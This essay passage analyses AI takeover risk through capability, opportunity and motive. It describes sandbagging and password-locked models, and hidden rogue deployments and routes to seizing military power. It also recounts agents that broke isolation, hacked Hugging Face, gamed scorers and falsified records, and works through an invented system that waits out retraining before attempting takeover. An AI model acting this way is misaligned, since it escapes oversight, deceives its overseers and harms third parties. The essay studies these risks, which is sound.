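Nobody can safely measure takeover capability by letting a system attempt a takeover. Harding and Sharadin list dangerous capabilities among those that standard benchmarks are unlikely to measure well. Evaluators instead test component skills such as hacking, persuasion, scientific research and long stretches of autonomous work. High scores on all of these would be alarming but would not show that a system could take over.

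A long plan can fail at any step. Suppose a plan has 20 independent steps, and a system has a 90 per cent chance of completing each and cannot retry. Its chance of completing the plan is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is about 82 per cent. A system could therefore be good at every step and still usually fail, and a modest improvement at each step could make it usually succeed. A system that notices its errors and recovers from them would do better than this calculation suggests.

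The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that AI could help at several stages of a cyberattack, such as identifying targets and writing malicious code, but could not reliably carry out a long attack without people, as TechInformed reported in *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. The attack on Hugging Face came only five months later, so evidence that AI can't combine its skills can go out of date quickly.

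A system may also lack skills that are hard to test. A takeover would depend heavily on strategic judgment, stealth and the ability to anticipate opponents, because people would respond to what the system did. Tests with fixed answers reveal little about these skills, since they don't include an opponent who reacts.

It is also easier for an AI to gain control of something than to keep it once people notice. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small *rogue deployments*, groups of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within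 months. Even so, defeating every government would take far more capability than surviving inside one company.

Anyone who argues that an AI's component skills would let it take over has to explain what it would gain control of, why that would be enough, and how it would keep control when people fought back. The AI would not need to be superhuman at everything, since many copies could divide the work and might persuade people to do some of it.

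### Whether AI could seize military power

Cotra's post on the Hugging Face attack describes one possible route to takeover. Agents would maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company, bring newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the company's security and monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gain control of its operations and of the development of later AI systems. By then, governments and armies might fully depend on those systems, which would make it possible to seize control by force.

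Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* argues that every country's military would eventually rely wholly on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Developers would probably train all these military systems in broadly similar ways. If the American and Chinese systems were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals.

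Cotra also considers a case in which no other AI can match one company's. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous gap in capability. The company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that would threaten even the US military. Cotra is concerned here about the company's power, but a misaligned AI that gained control of the company's operations could have the same advantage.

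In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing hard power would be much harder than Cotra's route suggests. Even an AI that wanted to do so would have to take control of existing weapons, build its own, or get militaries to stand down. It might try to make militaries stand down by threatening or persuading leaders, or by controlling something as powerful as the American nuclear arsenal.

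Much of Steckler's case concerns existing weapons. The US military has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Its equipment is generally physically guarded, disconnected from the internet and operated by people. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, and people still have to switch them on or load them onto catapults. Before AI could control the force, the military would have to replace much of this equipment with technology that is still theoretical.

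Steckler expects any such change to be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. Delays like these would give people time to become more alert to the risks. He accepts that an AI could overcome any one obstacle, but thinks it unlikely that it would overcome all of them.

Steckler and Cotra disagree mainly about the opposition an AI would face. Steckler starts from today's armed forces and doubts that they will change enough, while Cotra expects them to come to depend on AI. That dependence would also add to the AI's resources, since it could control drone fleets it would otherwise have to defeat. Cotra allows for AI systems on opposing sides to act together, but Steckler's point about offline equipment would hold however well they cooperated. The two may be closer on the chance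 of success than they first appear, since Cotra describes the final seizure of power as possible and Steckler describes it as improbable.

Steckler's case is strong for the present. An AI that captured every computer network tomorrow would still face millions of armed people with equipment it could not reach. His examples of slow modernisation are weaker evidence about the future, since an army can depend on new technology while keeping some of the old. The US Army of the 1940s, for example, relied on tanks and aircraft but still had a few horses.

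Cotra's argument also has a gap, because depending on a system does not by itself give that system control. If an army's planning software turned against it, the army might fight badly, but its soldiers would still have their weapons. To take control, the AI would need enough force of its own to defeat or deter them.

An AI might not need to defeat every military force that could oppose it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how small groups of people could use AI to seize power, observes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. This weakens any argument that rests on the size of the US military. But a coup replaces one human government with another and leaves other countries' forces intact, so disempowering humanity would take much more.

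### When a system does worse than it can

Even when an evaluator has fixed the chance of success, the resources, the allies and the opposition, a test may not show what a system can do. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may fail when he is distracted or the light is poor, even though his skill has not changed. Language models are also very sensitive to test conditions. A few worked examples in the prompt, or a request to reason step by step, can raise a model's score, so a low score may only mean that the evaluators have not found the right prompt. A high score can also mislead. If Kevin has memorised which of the test vases are fakes, his perfect score is no evidence that he could spot a new one.

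A system may also score badly because it did not try. Carlsmith distinguishes *capability development*, which makes an AI able to do a task if it tries, from *capability elicitation*, which gets it to try its hardest. He treats elicitation as a problem of motivation.

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that it could lead developers to deploy a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The model might underperform for strategic reasons of its own, or someone might have trained it to do so. To study the problem, the researchers *password-locked* some models, training them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

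Models can also underperform on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment that measured models' usual scores on a broad knowledge test, then prompted them to aim for a particular score. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Because the models were following prompts, this is evidence that they can underperform, not that they would choose to.

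*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing that choice. The researchers gave models cues about the consequences of an evaluation, without training them to deceive, and found that these cues could lower performance. In coding tasks, however, models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform and then produced correct code anyway. The paper suggests that having to write valid, executable code makes it harder to act on such an intention.

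A model can try to hide a skill and fail. That is less reassuring for persuasion or strategy, where an answer can be poor without being obviously broken. A system that wanted power would also have a reason to hide the abilities that would most alarm its overseers. If it scored badly on a test of those abilities, an evaluator could not tell from the score alone whether it was weak or had a motive to look weak.

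## Opportunity: access, permissions and defences

An operator can decide what to connect an AI system to, or take away a password, without being sure what the system can do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, builds a practical scheme on this idea. It points out that researchers have not agreed which capabilities and propensities would let an AI system escape human control, at what level these become dangerous, or how several might combine.

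### Two schemes for describing opportunity

Stix and colleagues divide a system's situation into three parts:

- *Deployment context* is the job people give the system, together with the setting in which it does that job.
- *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that its surroundings offer, such as an internet connection, an email account or a way to run code.
- *Permissions* are the actions it has authorisation to take using those affordances.

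The risk from an AI system depends on its job as well as its setting. A system that transliterates old documents for an army carries much less risk than one that helps the army choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe harm and could spread before people had time to respond. Their examples are military operations, critical infrastructure and AI research. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

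A system can have an affordance without the matching permission. For example, it might be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read posts. Permission to publish posts is useless if the system cannot reach the site.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a similar scheme in the second International AI Safety Report, which over 100 experts helped to guide. They say a loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment in which the system has, or can gain, the chance to do harm. They define "loss of control" as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They describe the environment by its *criticality* (the importance of whatever the AI interacts with), the AI's *access* (the resources and channels through which it can affect the world)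 and its *permissions*. For example, a system with access to cloud computing might be able to set up new machines and copy itself onto them, an opportunity that a customer service chatbot lacks.

Bengio and colleagues cite the *Playbook* as their source, and Stix contributed to both schemes, so the similarity between them is not independent support for either.

An invented deployment shows what each term covers. Suppose an electricity company uses Alder, the system from the first section, to plan repairs.

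| Alder's situation | Stix and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | What the company could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| It plans repairs for a working grid that supplies two million people | Deployment context | Criticality | Use Alder only to study old repair records |
| It can reach sensor readings, an email account and the grid's control software | Affordances | Access | Disconnect it from the control software |
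| It may read data, email repair crews and draft switching orders, but an engineer has to approve each order | Permissions | Permissions | Let it email only a few named employees |
| An engineer's password is in a shared folder that Alder can open | No separate term | No separate term | Delete the password and issue a new one |

The main difference is in the first row. Criticality describes how much depends on the grid, while deployment context also covers what Alder is there to do. If the company cut Alder's connection to the control software and only let it read sensor data, the grid would be just as critical, but Alder would have far less opportunity to disrupt it. Criticality is therefore better evidence of how bad a failure could be than of how much opportunity a system has.

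Neither scheme separates the opportunity in the last row from the others. The password could count as an affordance, since it is a useful resource in Alder's surroundings, but nobody meant to provide it. A list of what the company has granted would leave it out, so opportunity also includes gaps in defences.

Permissions are also ambiguous. The rule that an engineer must approve each order might be part of the control software, which would reject an unsigned order whatever Alder's goals were. Or it might only be a sentence in Alder's instructions. In that case it works only if Alder is disposed to follow it, so the company is relying on Alder's motives. An assessor who records both cases as "no permission" would overstate how well the company has limited Alder's opportunities.

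Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the affordances and permissions it needs for its task. They expect this advice to become harder to follow, partly because restrictions make systems less useful and people have strong incentives to deploy capable systems widely. They add that more advanced systems may persuade people to grant them more access, or may find ways around the limits.

### What safety rests on

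A description of a system's current access does not show how much its operator is doing to limit that access. Carlsmith addresses this with a vulnerability condition, which is based on the options a system has given its capabilities, its environment and its beliefs about the world. An option is dangerous if it would give the system a non-trivial chance of gaining power in ways its developers did not intend.

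Carlsmith compares the options an AI system would have if nobody tried to restrict it with those it still has when people do try. A *vulnerability condition* begins when the unrestricted system would have dangerous options. From then on, safety depends on active restriction, on the system's motives, or on both. He suggests judging what counts as unrestricted by imagining a highly incautious operator who isn't at all worried about AI systems seeking power. He accepts that this standard is rough. Two people could disagree about whether a company is in a vulnerability condition because they imagine operators with different degrees of carelessness.

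Alder has very little opportunity while it is sealed in its guarded building. But a careless company would have connected Alder to its data centres, where it would have had dangerous options. The company is therefore already in a vulnerability condition, and the seal keeps it safe. Replacing Alder with the much weaker predecessor from the first section, which could not take over even with broad access, would end that condition with respect to takeover.

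A vulnerability condition is *local* if the resulting power-seeking would not pose a serious risk of a full-scale loss of control. In Carlsmith's example, an AI could manipulate its own training to stop developers from changing its values, unless they succeeded in monitoring its thinking, but it could not escape or take over the world. The condition is *global* if failures of restriction and motive would have a non-trivial chance of leading to a full-scale loss of control, from which people might not recover. Carlsmith reads the common warning that people must get AI alignment right on the first critical try as a prediction that they will at some point enter a global vulnerability condition.

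People may also stop trying to block every dangerous option an AI has. Carlsmith calls this being *vulnerable to motivations*. A company might know that its AI could break through its security and copy itself to outside computers, and count on the AI not wanting to. The company running the obedient version of Alder is in this position. Thousands of copies are running and nobody reads most of the logs, so the company's safety depends on Alder's training having worked.

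An increase in opportunity can be hard to notice because the system's behaviour doesn't have to change. A company with strong security and an obedient AI might relax the security a little each month and see no incidents. By the end, no barrier would remain to stop the AI from acting on a hidden flaw in its motives.

Carlsmith thinks the default path to superintelligent agents leads to some kind of global vulnerability condition. People might have to rely on other advanced AI systems to restrict such an agent, but he does not assume that all of those systems could rebel too. Systems without long-term goals could do some of the work, such as checking code for hidden flaws. People could also use tools whose behaviour they can verify, and in some settings defence may be easy enough for a weaker system to hold back a stronger one.

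### When a system creates its own opportunities

People have supplied most of the opportunities in these examples, but a capable system may add to them. Suppose Alder finds the engineer's password in the folder where the company left it, recognises what it is for and uses it to approve its own switching orders. The company supplied part of the opportunity by leaving the password there, and Alder used it to create a larger one, its new power over the grid.

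Society is in what Stix and colleagues call a *state of vulnerability* when an advanced AI system has the capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could acquire them by itself. People might create this state by misjudging a system, accepting more risk in return for more usefulness, or trying to keep up with competitors. An AI system might also do so by getting around its restrictions.

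They argue that a society in this state would probably lose control eventually because, even if developers solved alignment, some AI system would malfunction in a way nobody had predicted. They use "loss of control" to mean events that do great damage and are hard to contain, up to human extinction, but they leave disempowerment out of their scope. The argument is less convincing for takeover. A random fault could black out a city, but it would be unlikely to lead a system through all the steps needed to seize power and hold it against opponents. Takeover also requires a system that seeks power, and an ordinary software error does not make a system do that.

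Separating capability from opportunity remains useful as long as people can change one without changing the other. If Alder is dangerous because it can open the shared folder, the company can delete the password and keep using the same model. If Alder would find another route whenever the company closed one, the company may need to use a weaker model or make sure its motives are safe. Researchers can apply the same separation in a factorial experiment by varying a model's opportunities independently of its other conditions.

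One practical test is whether a feasible change to the surroundings would remove the dangerous option and keep it from returning. Deleting a password would do this against a system that can only use passwords it happens to see, but not against one that can find unknown flaws in the software that checks passwords. The same building, network and rules could therefore give one system almost no opportunity and another a great deal.

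The distinction between capability and opportunity no longer holds when a system can defeat any restriction its operator could realistically impose. Such a system would lack opportunity only until it acted. A list of its permissions would describe its initial access without limiting what it could reach later, so an assessment of opportunity has to include what the system could gain by using the access it already has.

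Most systems have both opportunities they were granted and opportunities they created themselves, so assessors can list the two separately. Operators can use the first list to see what they can withdraw today and the second to see how far they misjudged the system's limits.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved both kinds of opportunity. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly one it had built for internal research. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used a software service inside the company to exchange messages and reach the internet. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems,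 which set off an alarm on 19 July.

The agents found previously unknown flaws in software, divided up the work and handed unfinished projects to one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. That is still little evidence of takeover capability. The agents got in one another's way, and Hugging Face locked out those still working on its systems.

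A system can pursue a dangerous option because it is mistaken about what that option would achieve. These systems already had a way to work out the answers to their tests, but they tried to fool the scoring program because they believed it would check for cheating. OpenAI says its version of the scorer did not run this check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI supplied much of the opportunity. The software service had its own internet connection, tens of thousands of agents were running at once, and some could run for days. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products, and it was not monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests. Hugging Face passwords and similar credentials were already exposed on the public internet.

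The agents then created opportunities that nobody had granted them, including the message board, the route to the internet and administrator rights on several systems. An OpenAI team had already seen an agent using unapproved messages and internet access in late May. In early July, when the company dealt with a related security problem, the leaders responsible did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests, but agents had a new board by 8 July.

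Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Many tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which pushed agents towards cheating. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, or questioned whether it was ethical, but usually carried on.

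Some of this behaviour counts as an attempt to gain power, because agents sought control of other people's computers when their overseers had not intended them to have it. The agents mostly wanted a passing score, and power was useful for getting one. They were not trying to take over the world. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. However, the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more harm in other circumstances.

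*Outcome.* Humanity kept its power to decide its own future, and the companies involved regained control of their systems. Commentators call the attack a loss-of-control incident, meaning that AI agents acted outside their operators' limits for several days. The attack does not meet the stricter definition of loss of control in the International AI Safety Report.

### Alignment failure or security failure?

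Many people who work on AI safety see the incident mainly as a failure of alignment, while many cybersecurity specialists blame the company's poor precautions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground but agree with the security specialists that the incident was primarily a security problem. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and that extra money will probably do more good if it is spent on controlling agents than on aligning them.

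OpenAI's findings give this claim some support. The company estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and surrounding software from its public ChatGPT product.

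Neither result is conclusive. OpenAI improved its monitors after it knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and the outside investigators did not assess its safeguards. Part of the hundredfold drop may also have come from a change in motive rather than opportunity, because instructions can change what a model tries to do as well as what it is able to do.

The main reply from alignment researchers is that security measures don't change the agents' dispositions. OpenAI found that agents increasingly tampered with their test environments and sent unauthorised messages during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training also rewarded some of the tampering, which may have made the model more likely to use similar tactics later. During the busiest period, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board joined the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues. Better isolation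 of the tests would have protected Hugging Face, but the same model might have behaved the same way at its next opportunity.

A few agents refused to take part, and others argued against particular tactics. The refusals show that training had left some agents with some restraint, but that offers little protection when hundreds of others can carry on without them.

Another reply is that more capable agents will get through better defences. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), published two weeks before Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, reported researchers' view that improved security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. OpenAI had tested the barrier around its agents, but the agents still got through it by combining previously unknown flaws. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false records of what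 an agent had done. The cases were small, obvious experiments aimed at fooling the scorer, but human overseers rely on the same kind of record.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They say controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that defenders will keep up only if companies invest in research, turn it into usable tools and reorganise so that staff use them. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They remain cautiously optimistic because the agents' behaviour was discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. They reject the assumption that an agent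 outside its operator's control is inherently catastrophic, and would rather build defences against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The incident needed both an opening and agents disposed to use it, so removing either would probably have prevented it. That makes it hard to say which failure was primary. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about prevention is strong in this case, since OpenAI had safeguards available that it did not use. It is a weaker guide to future systems, because it depends on defences improving at least as fast as agents' ability to get around them. An alignment failure that is easy to contain today could become hard to contain in a more capable model with the same dispositions.

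In Carlsmith's terms, the tests created at least a local vulnerability condition, because unrestricted agents had dangerous options. OpenAI believed it had blocked those options, so it had not knowingly decided to rely on the agents' motives. Where it was wrong, only the agents' own restraint could keep them from accessing other companies' computers.

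## Motive: when an AI would choose to seek power

A system can be misaligned enough to join the attack on Hugging Face and still have no use for control of the world.

"Misaligned" covers flaws in a system's values that range from slight to severe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. This system is misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow governments to increase tea drinking. Thorstad describes two much more severe forms of misalignment that could lead to human disempowerment. In *catastrophic underweighting*, a system treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it values some goal so strongly that achievable progress toward it would outweigh the harm of disempowering people.

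Misaligned systems are usually expected to seek power because of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for a very wide range of goals. But an agent may turn down useful power because it also cares about other things, just as Thorstad would not rob a bank even if the money would be useful to him. The argument for takeover therefore needs the stronger claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

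The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a hypothetical example of how a badly specified goal could lead to mass harm. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad doubts that an advanced system would interpret its instructions so crudely. He put the plan to GPT-4o, by then an old OpenAI model, which rejected it on the grounds that the point of curing cancer is to save lives.

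That answer is better evidence of what the model understood than of what it would do. Agents in the Hugging Face attack often voiced doubts about the attack but continued. Thorstad's stronger argument is that the known cases of systems learning the wrong goal, many of which involve very simple systems, are far less severe than a takeover would require.

### Three sets of prerequisites

In his 2025 essay on when to worry about AI power-seeking, Carlsmith sets out the conditions a system would have to meet before it sought power in the way that most worries people. These conditions concern its agency, motivation and incentives.

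There are four agency prerequisites:

- *Planning.* The system can make plans and carry them out, as an APS system does.
- *Behaviour driven by planning.* Its plans have to determine what it does. People can plan, but they often act without planning, and the same may be true of a language model.
- *Coherence.* The system has to stick to its plan. Someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops going fails this condition.
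- *Considering the option.* The plans it considers have to include one for gaining power. A system might never consider one because it would have rejected it anyway, or it might simply overlook a plan that it would have liked. Carlsmith compares the second case to a sociopath who feels no guilt but never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour. He finds it worrying to rely on a superintelligence making that kind of mistake indefinitely.

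To have a motive for seeking power, a system must care at least partly about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. Extra computers might help a system that only cares about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes, but it may not have time to hack into them.

A system might also value power for its own sake, which Carlsmith considers a real possibility. The usefulness of power would not explain this motive, so anyone arguing that systems would have it would need evidence that training produces that value.

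Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to produce systems that meet, or nearly meet, the agency and motivation prerequisites. A good AI employee has to make plans, follow them and care about results. He thinks existing agents already do these things, at least weakly, but finds it harder to judge whether they consider plans for seizing power or care about results far enough into the future.

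The time condition is the least certain to hold. Helping a company grow over five years requires some patience, but most tasks are much shorter. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, calls this a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk, which often assume that an AI will care about the entire future. Developers might still create such an AI by accident, for example by training it to minimise harm without excluding harm in the distant future.

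Even a system that meets all these conditions would seize power only if it had an incentive to, meaning that doing so looked better to it overall than its other options.

### Comparing takeover with the alternative

Carlsmith reduces the decision to a choice between the system's best plan for seizing power and its best option that does not involve seizing power. Four quantities describe how the system values them:

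- *Satisfaction* is how good it finds the best ordinary option.
- *Ambition* is how much it values the power it would hold if it succeeded.
- *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying.
- *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

He gives the example of an employee who is tempted to hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has about a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it. If she does, she will get $10 million but have to leave the country and live under another name. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her present job and salary, and her ambition on how much she wants $10 million that she can only spend as a fugitive. Her inhibition includes her reluctance to lie and steal. Her failure aversion depends mostly on how much she fears getting caught, since a failed hack that nobody noticed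 might do her little harm.

The choice can be written as an inequality, which is a simplification of Carlsmith's framework and not a formula of his. A system attempts to seize power if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S.

Here *p* is the system's own estimate of its chance of success, *A* is its ambition, *I* its inhibition, *F* its failure aversion and *S* its satisfaction with the best ordinary option. *A*, *I*, *F* and *S* all use the same scale, which measures how much the system values or dislikes each thing.

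Suppose that for Alder, the invented system from the first section, A = 10, I = 4, F = 8 and S = 2. While its access is limited, it gives itself a 50 per cent chance. The left side is then

0.5 × (10 − 4) − 0.5 × 8 = −1,

which is less than 2, so Alder does its ordinary work. The company then gives it broader access, and Alder's estimate rises to 95 per cent. The left side becomes

0.95 × (10 − 4) − 0.05 × 8 = 5.3,

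and Alder attempts a takeover, although none of its values has changed.

Rearranging the inequality gives the chance of success at which Alder would switch:

p > (S + F) / (A − I + F) = 10 / 14 ≈ 71%.

If success were certain, failure aversion would drop out and the condition would be A − I > S. This condition describes what a system would choose if it were sure of winning, which is close to what "motive" means when separated from capability and opportunity. Alder has that motive even when it judges the odds too poor to act.

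The next table changes one of Alder's values at a time.

| Alder's values | Alder attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| As before (A = 10, I = 4, F = 8, S = 2) | 71% |
| It finds its ordinary work more rewarding (S = 5) | 93% |
| It finds failure much worse (F = 50) | 93% |
| It has stronger inhibitions (I = 7) | 91% |
| It has very strong inhibitions (I = 9) | No chance is high enough |

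Making failure worse deters Alder only while a takeover attempt has a real chance of failing. But in the last row, Alder would not attempt a takeover even if success were certain.

Carlsmith calls shaping what a system values *motivation control*, and shaping the options it has *option control*. Better security is a form of option control, because it lowers *p*. He thinks discussions of AI alignment focus too much on extremes, such as on an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, or on security that would hold against an AI with the worst possible motives. Societies usually combine the two approaches, for example by making crime difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

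The inequality leaves out several things that could change the result. Alder may care what state the world would be in after a takeover. Carlsmith observes that someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom might not want it if they had to destroy it with nuclear weapons to get it. A real system also might not weigh its options by multiplying values and probabilities.

Its best ordinary option may also be to wait. Suppose Alder has an 80 per cent chance of success today, which makes the left side 3.2, more than the 2 it would get from ordinary work. It expects its chance to reach 95 per cent next year, which would raise the left side to 5.3, and thinks it 80 per cent likely that nobody will have retrained it by then. Even if it values being retrained at zero, waiting is worth about 0.8 × 5.3 = 4.2, so Alder waits, and an overseer would see another year of good behaviour.

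### What good behaviour shows

Alder's good record when takeover had a 50 per cent chance of success shows only that it did not consider trying worthwhile under those conditions. This is limited evidence about what it will do when it is stronger or has more access.

Developers can't safely test whether an AI would seek power by giving it a real chance to take over and watching what happens. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system only where bad behaviour would be survivable, but the system also has to behave well the first time it is in a situation where bad behaviour would not be. As a system becomes more capable, more situations become dangerous, so there are fewer in which to test it.

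He thinks confidence is still possible despite this. He is quite sure his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, though his friend has never had one. That confidence comes from a broad understanding of what his friend is like, and developers could try to gain a similar understanding of an AI. They can run far more controlled experiments on an AI than psychologists can on a person, and they may learn to inspect its internal reasoning. An AI that wanted to mislead them could make this harder by behaving well in the experiments for as long as it expected the results to affect how people treated it.

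Bad behaviour in tests is also limited evidence that an AI would attempt takeover. Carlsmith notes that flawed training might produce an AI that sometimes lies, cheats or seeks access it should not have, but would not try to take over the world as soon as it could. In terms of the inequality, such an AI might have weak inhibitions about cheating but strong ones about killing people, or too little ambition for takeover to be worth the effort.

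### Why the classic argument assumes that takeover is easy

In the best-known arguments for AI risk, Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky say little about this kind of calculation. Carlsmith thinks this is because they usually have in mind a superintelligent AI with a decisive strategic advantage. He uses Bostrom's term in a slightly stronger sense, to mean that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways.

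This assumption simplifies the inequality. If success is almost certain, *p* is close to 1 and failure aversion hardly matters. If there are many routes to power, the AI can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, so *I* is close to zero. The condition for an attempt is then roughly A > S, and even a slight preference for having taken over is enough.

In Bostrom's example, an AI tasked with making a single paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists and make a few spares. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows how little effort and risk takeover must involve for the argument to work. If the AI values complete certainty about its paperclip at 100 and its present confidence at 99.9, it would prefer a takeover that was sure to succeed. But with a 1 per cent chance that people would shut it down and destroy the paperclip,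 the attempt would be worth only 0.99 × 100 = 99, and the AI would do better to leave the world alone.

One worry, called the *nearest unblocked strategy*, is that an AI will get around its inhibitions. For example, an AI with a strict rule against killing might design another system to do the killing. Carlsmith replies that this may be less of a problem if developers can control an AI's inhibitions, because they could add broad ones, such as never doing anything its developers would not approve of. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he adds that practical alignment would be enough, since the AI only has to be safe on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. He concedes that this does not fully answer the worry, because an AI with long-term goals might still find a way around its inhibitions that its other values allow.

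Easy takeover does not guarantee that A will exceed S, either. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the next week with their family. Taking over the world would mean a month away from home, so they would stay, even if they had no moral objection to takeover. Defenders of the classic argument can reply that a powerful enough AI would find a way to have both, but that assumes still more power. They can also reply that most possible sets of goals would favour takeover. Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with the response that most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, but carmakers do not arrange the parts at random. How well developers can select an AI's goals is a question for experiment.

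The formal model in Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) shows how much an AI's choice to rebel depends on being sure of success. In one case, an AI faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step and values each later step's reward 1 per cent less than the one before. Cooperating is worth about 50 steps' reward to it, and seizing control is worth about 99, minus any losses from the fight. It therefore rebels unless it would lose more than about 49 steps' reward in the fight. But the model assumes that every rebellion succeeds. If the same AI had only an even chance of success, and failure meant shutdown, rebellion would be worth at most 49.5 steps' reward, and the AI would do slightly better by cooperating even if it lost nothing in the fight.

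If an AI lacks a decisive strategic advantage, anyone arguing that it would attempt takeover has to explain how bad failure would be for it, how much more it would gain from taking over than from its best ordinary option, and why its inhibitions would not block the few routes available. If the AI needs allies with different goals, the argument also has to account for sharing the gains with them, which lowers *A*.

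Carlsmith accepts that this is a gap in the case for concern, and says his own 2021 report was somewhat guilty of neglecting it. In the discussion below his 2024 essay, he wrote that he knew of no "very clean argument" for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AIs that could not take over very easily. The remaining case is a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

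### Whether lawful gain would beat takeover

The researcher Matthew Barnett objected in the same discussion that an AI able to take over might still do better by obeying the law. It could seek the right to own its labour, sell its services, and buy all the paperclips it wanted. War is expensive and risky, and other AIs would have reasons to resist a conquest. Barnett also argued that if conflicting values were enough to make takeover rational, people would have attempted it far more often, since their values conflict all the time.

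This is an argument that *S* in the inequality is high. One commenter replied that Barnett was really denying that takeover would be easy, since costs and risks make it hard. Barnett answered that a takeover could be easy and still not be worth it. If an AI would get one more paperclip from trade than from conquest, it should trade, even if it were certain to win.

That answer is logically correct, but whether trade would bring more depends partly on people. An AI does not have the option Barnett describes if its developer owns everything it produces and can retrain it at any time. Another commenter expected AIs to place almost no value on peaceful alternatives, because their goals would hardly overlap with ours. An AI with such goals might still want to trade, but only if people let it keep enough of the proceeds.

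The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Most people who might like to rule the world have almost no chance of succeeding, so the inequality predicts that they won't try. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of what an agent would do if it were nearly certain to win.

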